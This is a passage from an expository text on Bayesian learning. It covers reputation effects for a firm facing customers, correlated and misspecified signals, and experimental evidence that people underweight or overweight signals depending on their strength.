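The 0.16 is useless as a guarantee, because the firm can always earn 1 by choosing low effort. With the least reliable reviews, a firm that serves one customer a day and discounts the future at 5% a year is patient enough to earn at least 1.75.

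In the middle row, if customers were sure the firm was ordinary, the only equilibrium would be low effort in every period, with a payoff of 1. A 1% chance of commitment thus raises the payoff of a firm with δ = 0.999 by more than 80%.

A firm can do even better by imitating a type that makes high effort only two thirds of the time. If customers observe past effort, they still choose the customized product, and the firm earns 2⅓ per period. But this type is harder to tell from a firm that shirks half the time, so ε drops from 0.693 to 0.057. With δ = 0.999 and a prior probability of 1% on the type it imitates, the firm's guaranteed average payoff is 2.17 for this strategy and 1.99 for constant effort. With δ = 0.99, the guarantees fall to 0.71 and 1.87, so only a patient firm should aim for this reputation.

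Martin Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that the firm's reputation is temporary if customers see only noisy signals of effort, because customers eventually learn that the firm is ordinary. That happens too late to affect the guaranteed payoff of a firm that discounts the future. The guarantee fails if customers can avoid seeing the evidence. In another of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, customers learn nothing about effort unless they buy, and in one equilibrium nobody ever buys and the firm earns 0.

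Observers may also not know what the signals mean. Deb and Ishii (2025), in *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, study customers who don't know how signals relate to a firm's effort. The paper finds equilibria in which the firm earns much less than a committed firm would, even though customers think the firm might be committed. Customers can learn to forecast the signals correctly without learning whether the signals indicate high effort.

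### Signals that depend on each other

Dependence on the past makes learning harder to analyze in the reputation game, but in other cases it can make learning trivial. Brandl gives an example with three people whose signals each match the truth with probability ⅔. If the signals are correlated so that exactly two are right each time, the majority is always right. If everyone acts on their own signal in the first period, everyone then knows the truth. Similarly, if exactly two of one person's first three signals always match the truth, that person is certain after at most three periods. With independent signals of the same accuracy, the majority of three is wrong 26% of the time.

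These examples break the conditions of Brandl's ceiling on group learning, so they don't contradict it. Milder correlation also helps. Suppose two people receive strong signals that are almost never both wrong. Anyone who sees both learns at a rate close to ln 2 = 0.693, compared with 0.288 if the signals were independent. The rate cannot exceed ln 2 for signals of this accuracy, because the two signals disagree half the time and a disagreement carries no evidence. This contradicts Brandl's suggestion that such an observer could learn arbitrarily fast.

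Positive correlation between signals slows learning. In the extreme case where everyone in a group receives the same signal, nobody can learn faster than they would alone. Signals from a single source can also be correlated, for example if the source repeats its previous signal with probability ½ and otherwise sends a fresh strong signal. Each signal still matches the truth 75% of the time, but one that repeats the last provides only ln(0.875/0.625) = 0.336 nats of evidence, while one that differs provides the full 1.099. The average evidence per period falls from 0.549 nats with independent signals to 0.168, and the rate at which mistakes disappear falls from 0.144 to 0.045.

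An observer who treats these signals as independent will side with the majority. After a fixed number of periods this is nearly the best choice, because the correct total is 0.336 times the surplus of signals for P, plus or minus at most 0.762. But the observer will be far too confident. After a surplus of ten signals, they believe the odds are 59,049 to 1, when the true odds are between 14 and 62 to 1. If they stop as soon as one side is five signals ahead, they expect odds of 243 to 1 but have odds of about 5 or 12 to 1, depending on the first signal.

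### When neither hypothesis is true

So far one of the two hypotheses has always been true. Suppose instead that the signals come from a third distribution, R. The average step of the running total, ln(P(x)/Q(x)), is then

D(R||Q) − D(R||P).

The total drifts toward the hypothesis from which R diverges less, and the observer becomes more and more certain of it. For example, an observer is deciding whether a coin lands heads 50% or 75% of the time, but the true rate is 60%. The truth diverges from the first hypothesis by 0.020 nats and from the second by 0.054 nats, so the log odds in favor of the first grow by 0.034 nats per toss on average. After 1,000 tosses the total is typically about 34 nats, or odds of several hundred trillion to 1 for a false hypothesis. The observer can't detect the error from the posterior, but can detect it by comparing the favored hypothesis directly with the data,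 because about 600 heads is more than six standard deviations above the 500 it predicts.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied this situation in general and found that the posterior need not converge. This can happen with a fair coin if the only hypotheses are 25% and 75% heads. Both are equally far from the truth, so the total has no drift and moves up or down by 1.099 nats with each toss. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 96% probability that the observer considers one hypothesis at least 729 times as likely as the other, and the favorite keeps changing as tossing continues. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to models that a finite list of parameters cannot describe. They showed that the posterior gathers near the distributions with the smallest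 divergence from the truth, and gave conditions that determine how fast.

A wrong model also raises the bound on surprise. If the hypothesis that carries the prior π differs from the true distribution by η nats per period, the total expected surprise over t periods is at most ln(1/π) + ηt. In *The fragility of reputation effects*, Vong (2026) studies such errors in the game between the firm and its customers. For example, customers might think that a committed firm would get 67.7% good reviews when hard work can really produce only 66.7%. Vong concludes that even a vanishingly small error of this kind can remove a patient firm's whole gain from reputation, because customers come to see commitment as the worse explanation of the reviews.

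This is hard to reconcile with the bound. In the example, η is 0.00023 nats, while a customer has to be wrong by 0.057 nats to choose the standard product. A patient firm that always works hard would therefore lose at most about 0.4% of its customers to the standard product and earn at least 1.99. Customers may stop believing that the firm is committed, but only because they come to expect hard work from an ordinary firm too. Vong also shows that reputations survive if the firm can really produce the signals that customers expect from a committed firm. It is therefore harmless for customers to expect too low a share of good reviews, since the firm can match that share by shirking now and then.

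Wrong models can spread from person to person. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) studies groups whose members share both their beliefs and their ideas of what each hypothesis predicts. The members' predictions converge to a common set, and their beliefs then converge exponentially fast on the hypothesis that best explains the group's data under those predictions. In the paper's running example, 80% of people have been vaccinated but only 30% of severe cases are vaccinated, so the vaccine works. One person expects that 30% from an effective vaccine, while another expects only 1%. Both expect 80% from a useless vaccine.

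Alone, the second person concludes that the vaccine is useless, because the data diverge less from 80% (0.58 nats) than from 1% (0.78 nats). If the two people share only their beliefs, with equal influence, both correctly conclude that it works. If they also share their expectations and the second person has 90% of the influence on those, their common expectation for an effective vaccine becomes 1.4%, and both conclude that the vaccine is useless. With equal influence on expectations, the common expectation becomes 6.2%, and both correctly conclude that the vaccine works.

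### How people weigh signals

Observers may have the right model and still give signals the wrong weight. In 1968 the psychologist Ward Edwards reported that people needed two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should have. Psychologists call this *conservatism*. In a simple description, a person's log-odds change by w times the log-likelihood ratio, and Edwards's figure corresponds to w between 0.2 and 0.5.

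More recent experiments show that the weight depends on the strength of the signal. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, note that earlier experiments with a single symmetric signal never used one with an accuracy below 60%. Their first study used two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades, in mirrored proportions. A computer chose one of the decks with equal probability, and 500 online participants saw one card from it and stated the probability of each deck. The study used 16 signal strengths, from 0.02 to 3 nats.

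Augenblick and colleagues found that people gave too much weight to signals that were less than about 64% accurate and too little to stronger ones. The fitted weight for a signal of S nats is 0.88 · S^(−0.24).

| Accuracy of the signal | Fitted weight | Probability people state, by the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 1.53 | 0.538 |
| 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 0.953 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

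The participants were not simply reluctant to answer 50%. Of 72 people who saw a card from evenly mixed decks, 69 gave exactly that answer. The excess weight on weak signals shrank as people gained experience, and people with higher scores on a test of reflective thinking were more accurate at both ends. When people saw three cards at once, they gave each less weight than a single card, which may help to explain Edwards's lower figures. (The three-card questions always came later in the experiment, so practice could also have played a part.)

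The errors affected what people were willing to pay. In another part of the study they could buy up to three cards, the first for 50 cents. When a card's accuracy was 0.525 or 0.55, it was not worth its price, but most people bought at least one. When the accuracy was 0.73, the best choice was to buy all three, but 81% bought fewer.

Augenblick and colleagues attribute the pattern to uncertainty about signal strength. People know which way a signal points but only roughly how strong it is, so they shift their estimate of its strength toward a middling value. A second study varied the prior and found the same pattern. A third asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence about the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth, which are decisive.

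Augenblick and colleagues also studied settings with higher stakes, using over 5 million transactions in a sports betting market and about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows the true strength of the news in these markets, but if a belief π follows Bayes' rule, the average of its squared changes must equal the average fall in π(1 − π), whatever the source of the news. Option prices moved more than Bayes' rule implies when the outcome was months away, and by the implied amount or less in the last two weeks. Betting prices followed a similar pattern. This evidence is less direct than the experiments because prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs.

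*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, attributes such patterns to limited attention. It argues that they appear when people neglect one feature that affects a signal's strength, and that they can break down when people neglect several.

### What the wrong weight does to mistakes

Suppose an observer gives every signal the same wrong weight w. After t periods, their total is w times the correct one, so at even prior odds they make the same choices as someone with the correct weight, just as the sensors that squared their odds did. When the number of signals is fixed in advance, their chance of a mistake still falls at rate C. Only their confidence changes, growing at w · D(P||Q) nats per period instead of D(P||Q).

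Underweighting the signals but not the prior matters when the prior odds are uneven. With w = ⅓ and prior odds of 9 to 1 against P, the observer behaves like someone with the right weight and prior odds of 729 to 1. After 20 strong signals, they miss a true P 16% of the time, compared with 2.7% at the right weight. The surplus of signals they need to choose P is larger by a fixed four signals, so the long-run rate does not change.

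The wrong weight matters most to observers who decide when to stop. An observer of weak signals who wants odds of 99 to 1 should stop at a surplus of 46, after about 900 signals on average. With w = ⅓, they stop at a surplus of 138, after about 2,760 signals, and are wrong about once in a million times. With the fitted weight of 1.53, they stop at a surplus of 30, after about 540 signals, and are wrong 4.7% of the time instead of 1%.

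Weights that vary with a signal's strength can reduce the long-run rate itself, because the observer then no longer compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. This can't happen with the strong or the weak signal alone, since each source's steps are all the same size. But someone who receives both would let seven weak signals outweigh a strong one, when it should take eleven. For the operator of the leak detector, a ring is worth 11.5 nats and a silent period 0.105. The fitted curve, which is based on signals of at most 3 nats, would change these to 5.6 and 0.16. The operator would then need three times as many rings to conclude that there is a leak, and the overall chance of a mistake would fall at a rate of 0.040 instead of 0.074.
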